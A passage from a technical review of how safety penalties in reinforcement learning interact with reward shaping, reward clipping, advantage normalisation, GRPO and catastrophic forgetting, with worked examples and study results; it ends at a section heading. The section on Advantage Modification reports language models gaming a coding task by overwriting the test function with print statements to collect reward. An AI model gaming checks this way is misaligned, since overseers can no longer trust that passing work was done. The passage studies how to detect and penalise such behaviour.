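If the existing reward function already includes shaping, Carmel and Katz's printed code applies its multiplication after the shaping, which is the wrong order. To correct this, the engineer has to look inside that function and separate the task reward from the shaping. Knox and colleagues recommend keeping the two separate anyway, and reporting the return both with and without the shaping.

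Chane-Sane and colleagues' method, *CaT*, scales down all rewards after a violation and has a similar weakness. If it scales shaped rewards by 1 − δ, the agent loses δ times the difference between the return it could still have earned and the potential of its current state. There is therefore almost no penalty when the potential is close to that return.

Some methods *replace* the reward when the agent enters an unsafe state, and they too should do so before shaping. Suppose a robot stands next to both the goal and a patch of lava, in a state with a potential of 5, and shaping has added 5 to its total reward on the way there. Stepping into the lava ends the episode, and a penalty of −4 replaces the reward for that step. If the replacement comes before shaping, shaping then subtracts 5, which cancels the earlier 5 and leaves a total of −4, as intended. If the replacement comes after shaping,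 it also removes that subtraction, and the total is −4 + 5 = 1.

### Bonuses that can outbid a penalty

Much of the shaping in use has no guarantee. Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that 13 used shaping and another two arguably did. Examples include rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

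An additive penalty must also outweigh any bonus that is not potential-based. In the two-route problem, a bonus of b on the flagged step raises the threshold penalty from 1.71 to 1.71 + b.

Exploration bonuses, a common example, reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, which helps when the ordinary reward is rare. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, describe how these bonuses distort behaviour. In the "noisy TV problem", an agent stays with a source of random novelty instead of pursuing the task. Agents playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge show a version of this called "dancing with skulls", in which they seek out risky situations.

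If a novelty bonus shrinks with repeated visits, the penalty eventually outweighs it, but only after some violations. Suppose the flagged step carries a penalty of 3 and a bonus of 5/√n on the nth visit, while the long route is already familiar and earns no bonus. The short route then returns 6 + 5/√n, which exceeds the long route's 7.29 for the first 15 visits. If the bonus never shrinks, as with the noisy television, the penalty may never outweigh it.

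Shaping meant to improve safety can have the same problem. Nilaksh, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Barrier Functions Inspired Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, start from a *barrier function* h(s), which is positive while quantities such as joint angles stay inside chosen limits and negative outside them. They add

ḣ + kh

to the reward, where ḣ is the rate at which h is changing and k is a positive constant. (The paper calls this constant γ, but it isn't the discount factor.) The idea comes from control theory, where keeping ḣ + kh at zero or above guarantees that a system which starts inside the limits stays there.

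If we approximate ḣ by the change in h over one time step Δt, the added term splits into two parts:

[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + [k + (1 − γ)/Δt] h(s′),  with Φ = h/Δt

The first part is potential-based and, if the terminal condition holds, cannot change the best policy. Any change the term makes to the best policy therefore comes from the second part, which adds a bonus to the reward on every step the agent spends inside the limits and a penalty on every step outside them.

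The bonus can make an agent delay. In the two-route problem, suppose every step earns an extra reward b and the agent can wait at the start indefinitely. Waiting forever returns 10b and the short route returns 9 + 1.9b, so once b exceeds about 1.11, the agent does best by never leaving the start. This matters less for balancing a pole, one of the tasks in the experiments, because the aim there is to keep going as long as possible.

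In experiments on pole balancing and two simulated walking robots, agents learned 1.4 to 2.8 times faster with the barrier term, and in some cases used only 50–60% as much actuation effort. Nilaksh and colleagues also report better control on a real four-legged robot. Learning speed and actuation effort don't measure how often an agent violates constraints. The researchers state in a remark that the method gives no safety guarantee and does not imply safety during training. This conflicts with their claim elsewhere in the paper that the formulation "inherently satisfies constraints" and so needs no formal verification. The remark is correct, because enough task reward can always outweigh the penalty on h.

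The same issue arises with reward functions written by language models. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies generated rewards that may include penalties for lack of progress and that leave out the discount correction in F. It treats these rewards as having no guarantee of preserving the best policy, and warns that bonuses given on every step can favour longer episodes. Even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which path the agent prefers. If a language model rewrites such a reward, any penalty set beforehand would need to be checked again.

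### Potentials that depend on the action

Unsafe behaviour is often a matter of what the agent does rather than where it is, so a potential that also depends on the action looks attractive. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed one in 2003. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, give the formula as

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the agent's next action. The middle terms cancel as before, but the amount left over at the start is now Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. The agent therefore has to add it back when choosing, by picking the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

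Suppose the flagged action has a potential of 2 and all other actions have 0. The flagged step then earns −2, and the short route returns 7. An agent that picks the highest Q-value takes the long route, so the term acts as an ordinary penalty of 2. An agent that applies the correction adds the 2 back, gets 9, and takes the flagged route. The signs are easy to get wrong because a potential of −2, which looks like a way to mark the action as bad, adds 2 to its reward.

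A subtracted penalty combines correctly with action-dependent potentials only if the agent makes the correction. The guarantee therefore depends on code inside the learning algorithm, and a designer can't preserve it by changing the reward alone.

### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want to improve the potentials as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is possible if each step uses

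F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

so that the value added when the agent enters a state is the same value subtracted when it leaves. As Bahrpeyma explains, the source of the new potentials doesn't matter for the cancellation, but the timing does.

A penalty can fail if the shaping code uses different potentials for the same state when the agent arrives and when it leaves. Suppose the code uses a potential of 5 when the agent arrives in the state after the flagged step, but subtracts only 3 when it leaves. The agent keeps the difference of 2, which is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 at the start. A penalty of 2 would normally be enough, but the short route now returns 9 − 2 + 1.8 = 8.8, more than the alternative.

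This can easily happen in algorithms that learn from stored experience. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating a stored step. If the program recomputes the potential of the state the step leads to but keeps the old potential of the state it left, the cancellation fails. If it recomputes both with the current potentials, each step has the correct form, but the learner faces a slightly different problem each time the potentials change. The theorem doesn't cover how well it learns under those changes.

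*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images and text to help construct potentials, which the system keeps improving throughout training. The guarantee holds even for inaccurate potentials, so the model's mistakes can slow learning but should not change the best policy, provided terminal states have a potential of zero and the timing is right. A subtracted penalty should therefore keep its threshold.

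*PGPO* (2026) applies the idea to agents that complete tasks over many turns. It estimates potentials from groups of attempts that pass through the same state, then uses the differences in potential to assign credit to each step. This changes the learning signal instead of adding F to the reward, so the 1999 theorem doesn't by itself show that a penalty would keep its strength.

### Converting any bonus into a harmless one

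Several methods try to convert any reward bonus into a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. A penalty is a negative bonus, so a method that succeeds will also prevent the penalty from changing the best policy.

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed learning the potential during training. Alongside its ordinary Q-values, the agent learns a second set of values from the negative of the desired bonus and uses them as a changing, action-dependent potential. Once these values settle, the shaping term equals the desired bonus on average. They argued that the agent needs no correction when choosing actions if the potential starts at zero.

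In the first test, an agent on a 20 × 20 grid had to reach the opposite corner and got advice to move right or down. When the advice was added directly as a bonus, the agent found a loop that let it collect the bonus repeatedly, and it got worse at reaching the goal over time. With the converted bonus, it learned faster than an agent without advice.

Behboudian and colleagues found a flaw in the guarantee. The original proof adds up the shaping terms from the start of learning, which leaves only the initial potential of zero. But the agent chooses actions at later times t, when the sum leaves the current potential Φₜ(s, a), which is no longer zero. If the potential settles so that the shaping term equals the desired bonus on average, the agent is maximising the task reward plus that bonus, which can change the best policy. The grid experiment didn't reveal this because its advice was good.

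Correcting the action choice restored the guarantee, but good advice no longer sped up learning. Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed *PIES*, which biases the agent's choices towards the advice at first and gradually reduces that bias to zero. In their experiments, good advice made learning faster and misleading advice did not stop the agent from finding the best policy. The influence of a safety penalty supplied as advice would also fade to zero.

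Other converters subtract the bonus later. Forbes and colleagues describe an earlier method of theirs, PBIM, that subtracts the total of an episode's bonuses, adjusted for discounting, on the last step. A more general version can subtract them sooner. In Montezuma's Revenge, neither these methods nor PIES did better than an ordinary exploration bonus.

*ADOPS* changes a bonus only when the bonus would alter which action is best. It estimates the value of the task reward and the bonus separately, and reduces the bonus on an inferior action until that action is just below the best one. Suppose a penalty of 2 has lowered the short route to 7, and the flagged step also earns an exploration bonus of 5. ADOPS would cut the bonus to just under 0.29, which keeps the long route ahead at 7.29. The method did better than the ordinary bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. Its guarantee assumes accurate value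 estimates, but a neural network's estimates are only approximate.

With all these converters, the penalty has to be part of the task reward. If an engineer passes it in with the bonuses instead, PBIM adds it back later. In the two-route problem, PBIM offsets a penalty of 2 on the first step by adding 2/0.9 = 2.22 on the second, so the short route's return is 9 again. ADOPS would also still rank the flagged route first, because it would treat the penalty as a distortion to correct. It is therefore risky to treat a converter as a "black box" when it is designed to cancel the effect of what is passed into it.

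### Which combinations work

In the table, "potential-based shaping" means shaping that meets the conditions on discounting and terminal states.

| Combination | Effect on the best policy | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract p and add potential-based shaping, in either order | Same as with the penalty alone | Keeps its full strength |
| Write the penalty itself as a potential | Same as with no penalty | Can guide learning but forbid nothing |
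| Multiply by α, then add potential-based shaping | Same as with α alone | Keeps the strengths and weaknesses of α |
| Add potential-based shaping, then multiply by α | May change | Depends on the potentials and can vanish |
| Replace the reward with a fixed penalty, then add potential-based shaping | Same as with the replacement alone | Keeps its full strength |
| Add potential-based shaping, then replace the reward | May change | Weaker where the potential before the violation is positive |
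| Subtract p and use action-dependent potentials | Same as with the penalty alone, if the agent corrects its action choice | Keeps its full strength under the same condition |
| Subtract p and use changing potentials | Same as with the penalty alone, if potentials match on arrival and departure | Keeps its full strength under the same condition |
| Subtract p and add an exploration bonus or barrier term | May change | Has to outweigh any extra reward for flagged behaviour |
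| Pass the penalty through a converter such as PBIM or ADOPS | Same as with no penalty | Cancelled |

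## Does the learning algorithm receive the penalty the designer wrote?

The thresholds so far apply to a learner that receives exactly r − p. Many learning programs clip, rescale or compare rewards first, which can shrink, enlarge or remove a penalty. The same penalty can therefore work with one implementation and fail with another, which limits how far a designer can treat the learning algorithm as a black box.

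Published descriptions often leave these steps out. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared the standard code for PPO with the paper that introduced it. They found nine extra steps in the code that the paper barely described or didn't mention, two of which change the reward. Reward scaling was among the steps needed for the best results on two simulated robots, so switching it off can make the agent perform worse.

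### Clipping

Reward clipping replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest end of that range. DQN, a program that learned to play dozens of Atari games, clips rewards to between −1 and 1 so that the same settings suit games with very different scores. If a designer subtracts 1 for scratching a wall and 100 for hitting a person, this clipping turns both penalties into −1, and an agent trained this way will prefer hitting one person to scratching a wall twice.

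In the two-route problem, clipping also reduces the goal reward from 10 to 1, so the short route returns 0.9 and the long one 0.729. A penalty of 1 outweighs the difference of 0.171 if it arrives immediately. If it arrives 50 steps after the decision, it is worth at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, at the start. A penalty of 332 would have been enough at that delay without clipping, but with clipping no penalty can outweigh the difference if the delay is longer than 16 steps.

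Clipping can also remove the penalty when the flagged step earns a large reward. If the step earns 10 and the designer subtracts 8, the remaining 2 is clipped to 1, just as an unpenalised 10 would be. A reward modifier of α = 0.1 has no effect here either, because it reduces the 10 to 1, the same value that clipping alone gives.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) showed that clipping changes behaviour in practice. In Ms. Pac-Man, an agent trained on clipped rewards did not favour ghosts over pellets, although ghosts are worth far more. The paper replaced clipping with Pop-Art, which rescales the values that the network learns and adjusts the network's last layer so that the change of scale doesn't alter its predictions. With Pop-Art, the agent hunted ghosts. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of 57 games. It did worse on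 some others, such as Time Pilot, where shooting at everything scored more in the long run than chasing the large rewards. Pop-Art's advantage for penalties is that a penalty of 100 remains a hundred times as bad as a penalty of 1.

### Dividing by a running deviation

Other programs divide rewards by a measure of how much they vary. In Stable-Baselines3, a Python library of learning algorithms, *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_normalize* divides each reward by a running standard deviation of the discounted sum of rewards, then clips the result to between −10 and 10 by default.

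Dividing every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. The code also avoids subtracting the average reward, which would add a constant to every step and could make it worthwhile to end an episode early, as in Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum task. But the penalty itself affects the divisor. Suppose violations occur at random on a share q of steps, and the penalty p is much larger than any task reward. In long episodes, the deviation is then roughly

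p √(q / (1 − γ²))

With γ = 0.99, p = 1,000 and violations on 1% of steps, the divisor is about 709. The penalty becomes −1.41 and a task reward of 1 becomes 0.0014. Raising p to 10,000 leaves the penalty at −1.41 and shrinks the task reward to 0.00014. The ratio between them is still what the designer intended, but a neural network may learn poorly from such a small task reward.

Once violations become rarer than about one step in 5,000, clipping reduces the penalty relative to the task rewards, and reduces it further as the agent becomes safer. At one violation in 100,000 steps, the scaled penalty would be about −45, but clipping limits it to −10. A penalty of 1,000 then has the same weight against the task rewards as an unclipped penalty of about 224.

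The divisor also depends on the history of the run. According to Gymnasium's documentation, a similar wrapper doesn't scale rewards correctly if it has just started or if the policy has changed recently. A team that resumes training without the saved statistics may therefore give the agent a different penalty than before.

### Normalising advantages

An *advantage* measures how much better an outcome was than expected. PPO and similar algorithms make actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely. Many programs adjust the advantages in each small batch of experience by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, as *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists this among PPO's common implementation details.

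Normalising advantages within a batch preserves their relative sizes but discards their overall scale. In a batch of 1,000 steps, a single outlier can reach a magnitude of at most about 31.6 after normalisation. If one step carries a penalty of 1,000 and the other advantages typically differ by 1, the penalised step's advantage becomes about −31.6 and the other differences shrink to about 0.03. A penalty of a million would also give about −31.6, but it would shrink the other differences so much that the batch would provide almost no learning signal about the task.

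Normalisation can also amplify a tiny penalty when it is the main remaining difference between steps. *Muesli* (2021) notes that normalised advantages don't become small even when the policy is close to optimal.

### Scoring answers against each other

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, applies the same normalisation to much smaller sets. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is

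A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

GRPO therefore doesn't need a second network to predict the expected reward. The group average takes its place.

Suppose all four answers in a group would earn a reward of 1, but each is flagged and loses p. Each reward then equals the group average, 1 − p, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the penalty, however large it is. This is common when the unwanted behaviour is widespread. If the model misbehaves in 99% of its answers, all four are flagged in about 96% of groups. With 16 answers per group, all 16 are flagged in about 85% of groups.

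If the flag marks only one of the four answers, the average reward is 1 − p/4, so the flagged answer is 3p/4 below average and the others are p/4 above it. The standard deviation is 0.433p. Dividing by it removes p, leaving −1.73 for the flagged answer and +0.58 for each of the others. (Some programs compute the deviation with n − 1 instead of n, which gives −1.5 and +0.5.) Either way, a penalty of 0.001 has the same effect as a penalty of 1,000. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per group, only the sign of the difference in reward remains.

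The size of p matters again when the answers differ in other ways. In the next example, two answers are correct and earn 1, two are wrong and earn 0, and one of the correct answers is flagged.

| Penalty p | Advantage of correct, unflagged answer | Advantage of correct, flagged answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
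| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| 100 | +0.59 | −1.73 | +0.57 |

With p = 0.5, training still encourages the flagged answer, because its advantage becomes negative only when p exceeds 2/3. With p = 100, training encourages wrong answers almost as strongly as the correct one, because the penalty makes the divisor much larger. Choosing a very large penalty to be safe can therefore stop the model from learning the task.

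Small penalties can also become unexpectedly strong. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models on household tasks in a text-based game, with a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions. If one of four attempts succeeds, penalising one of the failures puts its advantage only about 0.02 below that of the other failures. If all four fail and one is penalised, the penalty is the only difference between their rewards, and the gap grows to 2.31, about 100 times as large.

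In Wang's main experiments, models received a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. Under ordinary normalisation, task success fell to 1% or less at all three bonus coefficients tested, from 0.01 to 0.1, while the models learned to make their surroundings predictable. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level reached without the bonus. Models trained with the invalid-action penalty but no bonus didn't collapse, so strong amplification isn't always harmful.

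### Normalising each reward separately

If a program adds the task reward and the penalty before normalising, both share one divisor. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the result. A cost with weight λ has an effective weight of

λ σ_C / σ_S

where σ_C is the standard deviation of the cost within the group and σ_S that of the combined reward. The penalty's real weight therefore varies from prompt to prompt.

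Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward within the group first, then add the results with chosen weights and rescale across the whole batch. In the example with two correct and two wrong answers, let w be the weight of the flag. Before the final rescaling, the advantages are:

- 1 + 0.58w for the correct, unflagged answer
- 1 − 1.73w for the correct, flagged answer
- −1 + 0.58w for each wrong answer

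The size of p no longer matters, and w now has the effect that p had. Training discourages the flagged answer once w exceeds about 0.58. A very large w still makes the difference between right and wrong answers small by comparison.

Separate normalisation doesn't help when every answer is flagged, since the flag still contributes 0. It also makes rare violations count for more. The gap between a flagged and an unflagged answer is 2w when half the group is flagged, but 4.13w when one answer in 16 is. If the flag is a classifier's score, even noise can become a full penalty. Scores of 0.010, 0.010, 0.010 and 0.011 give the last answer −1.73, the same as a certain violation among three clean answers. Programs usually add a small constant ε to the divisor. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that this stabilises rewards that hardly vary. But an ε of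 10⁻⁶ is too small to help here.

The experiments mostly favour normalising each reward separately. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Over five runs, separate normalisation averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for ordinary GRPO. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that adding two rewards before normalising let one of them dominate the learning signal by roughly a factor of ten.

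Girgis and colleagues trained a driving model with fixed weights on safety and progress. Training lowered its overall score on real scenes from 0.65 to 0.46 when they summed the rewards before normalising them, and to 0.62 when they normalised each reward separately. The score rose, to 0.77, only when they also let the weights adjust during training to meet set safety limits.

Dropping the standard deviation restores the effect of p. If one answer in a group of four is flagged, it then gets −0.75p and the others get +0.25p. This change prevented the collapse in Wang's experiments, but in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling task, the model trained this way got the required format right 0% of the time.

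Changing the weights may also have less effect than expected. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. Halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, because staying short was much easier than being correct. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With separate normalisation, this raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

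### Advantage Modification

*When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) proposes Advantage Modification, which, despite its name, changes the reward before GRPO computes the advantages. In the paper's coding task, the model can overwrite the function that tests its code. Code that compiles earns 0.5 and passing every test earns another 3, so a model that replaces the tests with print statements can earn 3.5 without solving the problem.

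The flag comes from the model's internal activations. Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences that differ in whether the speaker takes an illegitimate shortcut, and used the average difference in activations as a "shortcut" direction. They score each answer along this direction and standardise the scores within the group to give z. They say the score uses activations at the last token of the prompt, but this is probably a slip, because those activations would be identical for every answer to the same prompt.

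Only answers with an above-average score lose reward, in one of two ways:

r′ = r − αz  (additive)

r′ = r · (1 − ασ(z))  (multiplicative)

Here σ(z) is the logistic function, which lies between 0.5 and 1 when z is positive. The table shows the results with α = 2. "Cheating" is the share of test problems on which the model rewrote the tests when it could, and "Solved" is the share it solved when it couldn't rewrite the tests.

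| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheating | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: cheating | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction suppressed while generating | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Additive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
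| No access to the tests during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The multiplicative version also cut cheating from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B. Wu and Tang attribute its advantage over the additive version to the way it reduces high rewards the most. A simpler explanation may be that the two versions aren't equally strong at the same α. With α = 2, the multiplier is negative for every positive z, so a successful cheat with z = 1 receives a reward of −1.62. Under the additive version, the same cheat receives 1.5, still more than honest code that compiles but fails the tests. With α = 1, the cheat would receive 0.94 under the multiplicative version, and Phi-4-mini's cheating rate was indeed still 84.0% at that setting.

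Because the score is relative, some answers score above average even when none of them cheats, so an honest, correct answer can lose its whole reward. This did little measurable damage when the model couldn't edit the tests during training. In that setting, Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems with the multiplicative version and 15.2% without it.

Wu and Tang say they apply the penalty before normalisation so that normalisation doesn't undo it, but the worked examples show that normalisation can still cancel the penalty's size. A penalty subtracted from the normalised advantage would keep its size, and would still discourage all four answers when all are flagged. But lowering the probability of every answer raises the probability of other text the model might write, including nonsense.

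### Checking what the learner receives

An engineer can find most of these problems by logging the signal after all transformations, separately for flagged and unflagged cases. Stable-Baselines3 has a function, get_original_reward(), that returns the reward from before its own scaling, so the two are easy to compare. It helps to check:

- how often clipping changes a flagged reward, and the running divisor at that moment
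- whether the final signal changes when p is ten times larger
- what share of groups have every answer flagged, or none
- how often a flagged answer still gets a positive advantage
- how much the task reward and the penalty each vary within a group

Wang notes that a program could monitor how much of the variation within a group comes from the added bonus, although Wang's experiments logged only batch averages. Before training, the engineer can also test the program by feeding it a few made-up rewards, such as 1, 1, 1 and 1 − p, and comparing its output with a hand calculation.

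If the program subtracts the penalty after clipping and scaling the rewards, the penalty keeps its size, but the designer has to choose p to suit the scaled rewards instead of the original ones.

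## Why can an agent still act unsafely when every unsafe action is correctly flagged?

An agent can still commit violations, both while it learns and long after it has mastered its task, even if the flag marks every violation and nothing else and the learning algorithm receives the full penalty.

### Learning from violations

An agent with no prior knowledge has to commit at least one violation before a penalty can teach it anything, and one is often not enough. In the two-route problem, suppose an agent trained without a penalty correctly values the short route at 9 and the long one at 7.29. The designer then adds a penalty p, and each trip along the short route moves the agent's estimate a tenth of the way towards its new value. The size of p determines how many more times the agent takes the flagged action before it switches:

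| Penalty p | New value of the short route | Violations before the agent switches |
|---|---|---|
| 1.72 | 7.28 | 49 |
| 2 | 7 | 19 |
| 10 | −1 | 2 |
| 100 | −91 | 1 |

A larger penalty prevents some violations, but never the first one. Random exploration causes more violations. An agent that chooses randomly between two routes on 2% of trips takes the flagged route on about 1% of trips for as long as it keeps exploring.

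An agent may need more accidents to learn from a penalty when the harm comes long after the decision that caused it. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) points out that an agent has to violate a constraint often enough for the penalty to spread back through its value estimates. The simplest form of Q-learning moves the penalty back by one state each time the agent repeats the route, so if the harm appears 50 steps after the decision, the agent has about 50 accidents before they affect the decision at all. Many algorithms move the penalty back faster, but they still learn from accidents.

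Unsafe actions can return when the environment changes. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports short bursts of violations when the agent meets unfamiliar conditions.

### Forgetting what a violation costs

A table of Q-values keeps the entry for a dangerous action unchanged until the agent tries that action again. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so training on safe states can change its estimates for dangerous ones. As the agent becomes safer, it collects fewer violations to correct those estimates, and the estimates can drift until the agent rates the dangerous action highly again. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

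DQN and SAC learn from a *replay buffer*, a store of recent experience that discards the oldest steps when it is full. If the buffer holds a million steps and the agent commits one violation per 100,000 steps, the buffer contains about ten violations. Only about one in 3,000 random batches of 32 steps includes a violation.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) studied this problem in DQN in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. The 2018 revision describes a game called Adventure Seeker, in which the player stands on a hill that rises to the right. Each move shifts the player by a hundredth of the hill's width, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward at each step rises from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right, but going over either edge ends the game. A good policy is to move right when the player is below some height and left when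 the player is above it. DQN quickly learned to avoid falling, but after further training it always moved right.

One remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network F that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within a few steps. The agent then learns from the reward r − λF(s′), where s′ is the next state and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A separate buffer stores the states that came shortly before each catastrophe and supplies half of every training batch for F. F therefore keeps learning from past catastrophes after the agent has stopped causing them.

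In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, ordinary DQN settled into a constant failure rate. Intrinsic fear did far better, but only if the warning came early enough. When F flagged only states within five steps of failure, some runs still had many failures because the agent could no longer keep the pole from falling, so Lipton and colleagues extended the range to 20 steps. Replaying catastrophes more often without F did not help.

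The method also raised scores in three Atari games, and in Asteroids the agent lost fewer lives. In Seaquest the agent scored more but lost lives about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a strong incentive to trade lives for points.

These experiments are good evidence of forgetting but weaker evidence about penalties. Lipton and colleagues state that large negative rewards don't solve the problem. Yet in both toy tasks, as they describe them, ordinary DQN received no explicit penalty for failing and lost only its future rewards. Their main theorem limits how much intrinsic fear can reduce the reward, but it doesn't limit the number of catastrophes. If the best policy is in danger at most a share ε of the time and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward falls by at most λε. With ε = 1% and λ = 40, the value used in Adventure Seeker, the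 average reward could fall by up to 0.4.

F also overstates the risk, as Zhang and Guo's classifier can, because it trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states.

### Penalising catastrophes or blocking them

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested explicit penalties against human intervention in three Atari games. They defined a catastrophe for each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched the agent play and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. A classifier called the Blocker, trained on the person's decisions, then took over for another 12 to 24 hours. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked attempt.

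The comparison agents received the same kind of penalty, but nothing blocked their actions after the human phase ended. The experiment therefore compares penalties alone with penalties plus blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best return any agent achieved, so no agent could earn enough reward to offset a catastrophe.

Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Penalties alone greatly reduced the total, but the catastrophe rate never appeared to be approaching zero. Adding the Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders and cut the death rate in Road Runner from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Space Invaders is a weaker test of penalties, because the program clipped all rewards to +1 or −1.

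To find out why the penalised agents never became fully safe, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the blocked Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe. The table gives the average number of attempts per episode.

| How the agent chooses actions | While still learning | With learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

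Always taking the most probable action increased the attempts while the agent was still learning, which suggests that random choices were not the main cause. Switching off learning reduced the attempts, whether the agent sampled its actions or always took the most probable one. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. This is more direct evidence of forgetting under a large penalty, although it comes from one game and one algorithm, A3C. Ending training stops the drift, but if training ends when that probability is high, the deployed policy may often take the dangerous action.

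Newer experiments suggest that forgetting is still a problem. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned four parking tasks in sequence. PPO showed signs of forgetting after the task changed, while SAC kept its earlier skills only while enough old samples remained in the replay buffer. The experiment tested parking skills rather than penalties, but it supports Lipton and colleagues' explanation.

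*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) found that, in changing environments, three safe-learning methods had lower safety costs than ordinary PPO but forgot more. Protecting what the network had learned did not ensure safety by itself. One method designed to preserve "safe" weights had the highest average reward in one comparison but also committed more violations.

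Language models can forget safety training too. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained two models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, then trained them further on a general set of instructions. With a suitable setting, its method preserved more of the safety reward as the models changed.

The Blocker keeps working even if the agent forgets what it has learned, but blocking can require a lot of human labour. In Pong, a person took about 0.8 seconds to judge each observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes. Collecting them therefore took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid catastrophes and attempted one only every 100,000 observations, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

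Researchers still use human intervention to train robots, sometimes with penalties. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that gives the robot a negative reward whenever a person steps in. The paper's own system trains a second agent to decide when to intervene and what to do, and a person can still take over as a last resort.

### When the safest route is still risky

An agent that remembers every penalty may still have accidents if no useful action is completely safe. Suppose the long route now carries a 10% risk of a violation, while the short route always causes one. The agent can also stay where it is, for a return of 0. Each violation costs P, charged at the start so that discounting doesn't reduce it:

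- The short route returns 9 − P.
- The long route returns 7.29 − 0.1P.
- Staying put returns 0.

The long route beats the short one when P is above 1.71/0.9 = 1.9, and it beats staying put when P is below 72.9. Between these values, the optimal policy always takes the long route and has a violation in 10% of runs, so raising P from 2 to 70 makes no difference. Above 72.9, the agent does nothing, so it has no violations and never reaches the goal.

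The range of useful penalties narrows as the risk grows:

| Risk on the long route | Smallest P for which the agent takes it | Largest P for which the agent takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.73 | 729 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 72.9 |
| 50% | 3.42 | 14.6 |
| 81% | 9 | 9 |

At risks above 81%, the agent never takes the long route, whatever the penalty is.

A larger penalty can make the agent safer without stopping it only if a safer way to do the task exists. Suppose a third route takes six steps and has a risk of 1%. It returns 5.90 − 0.01P, which is better than the 10% route once P exceeds about 15.4. The penalty sets how much reward the agent will give up to avoid a given amount of risk.

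### What driving rewards imply about crashes

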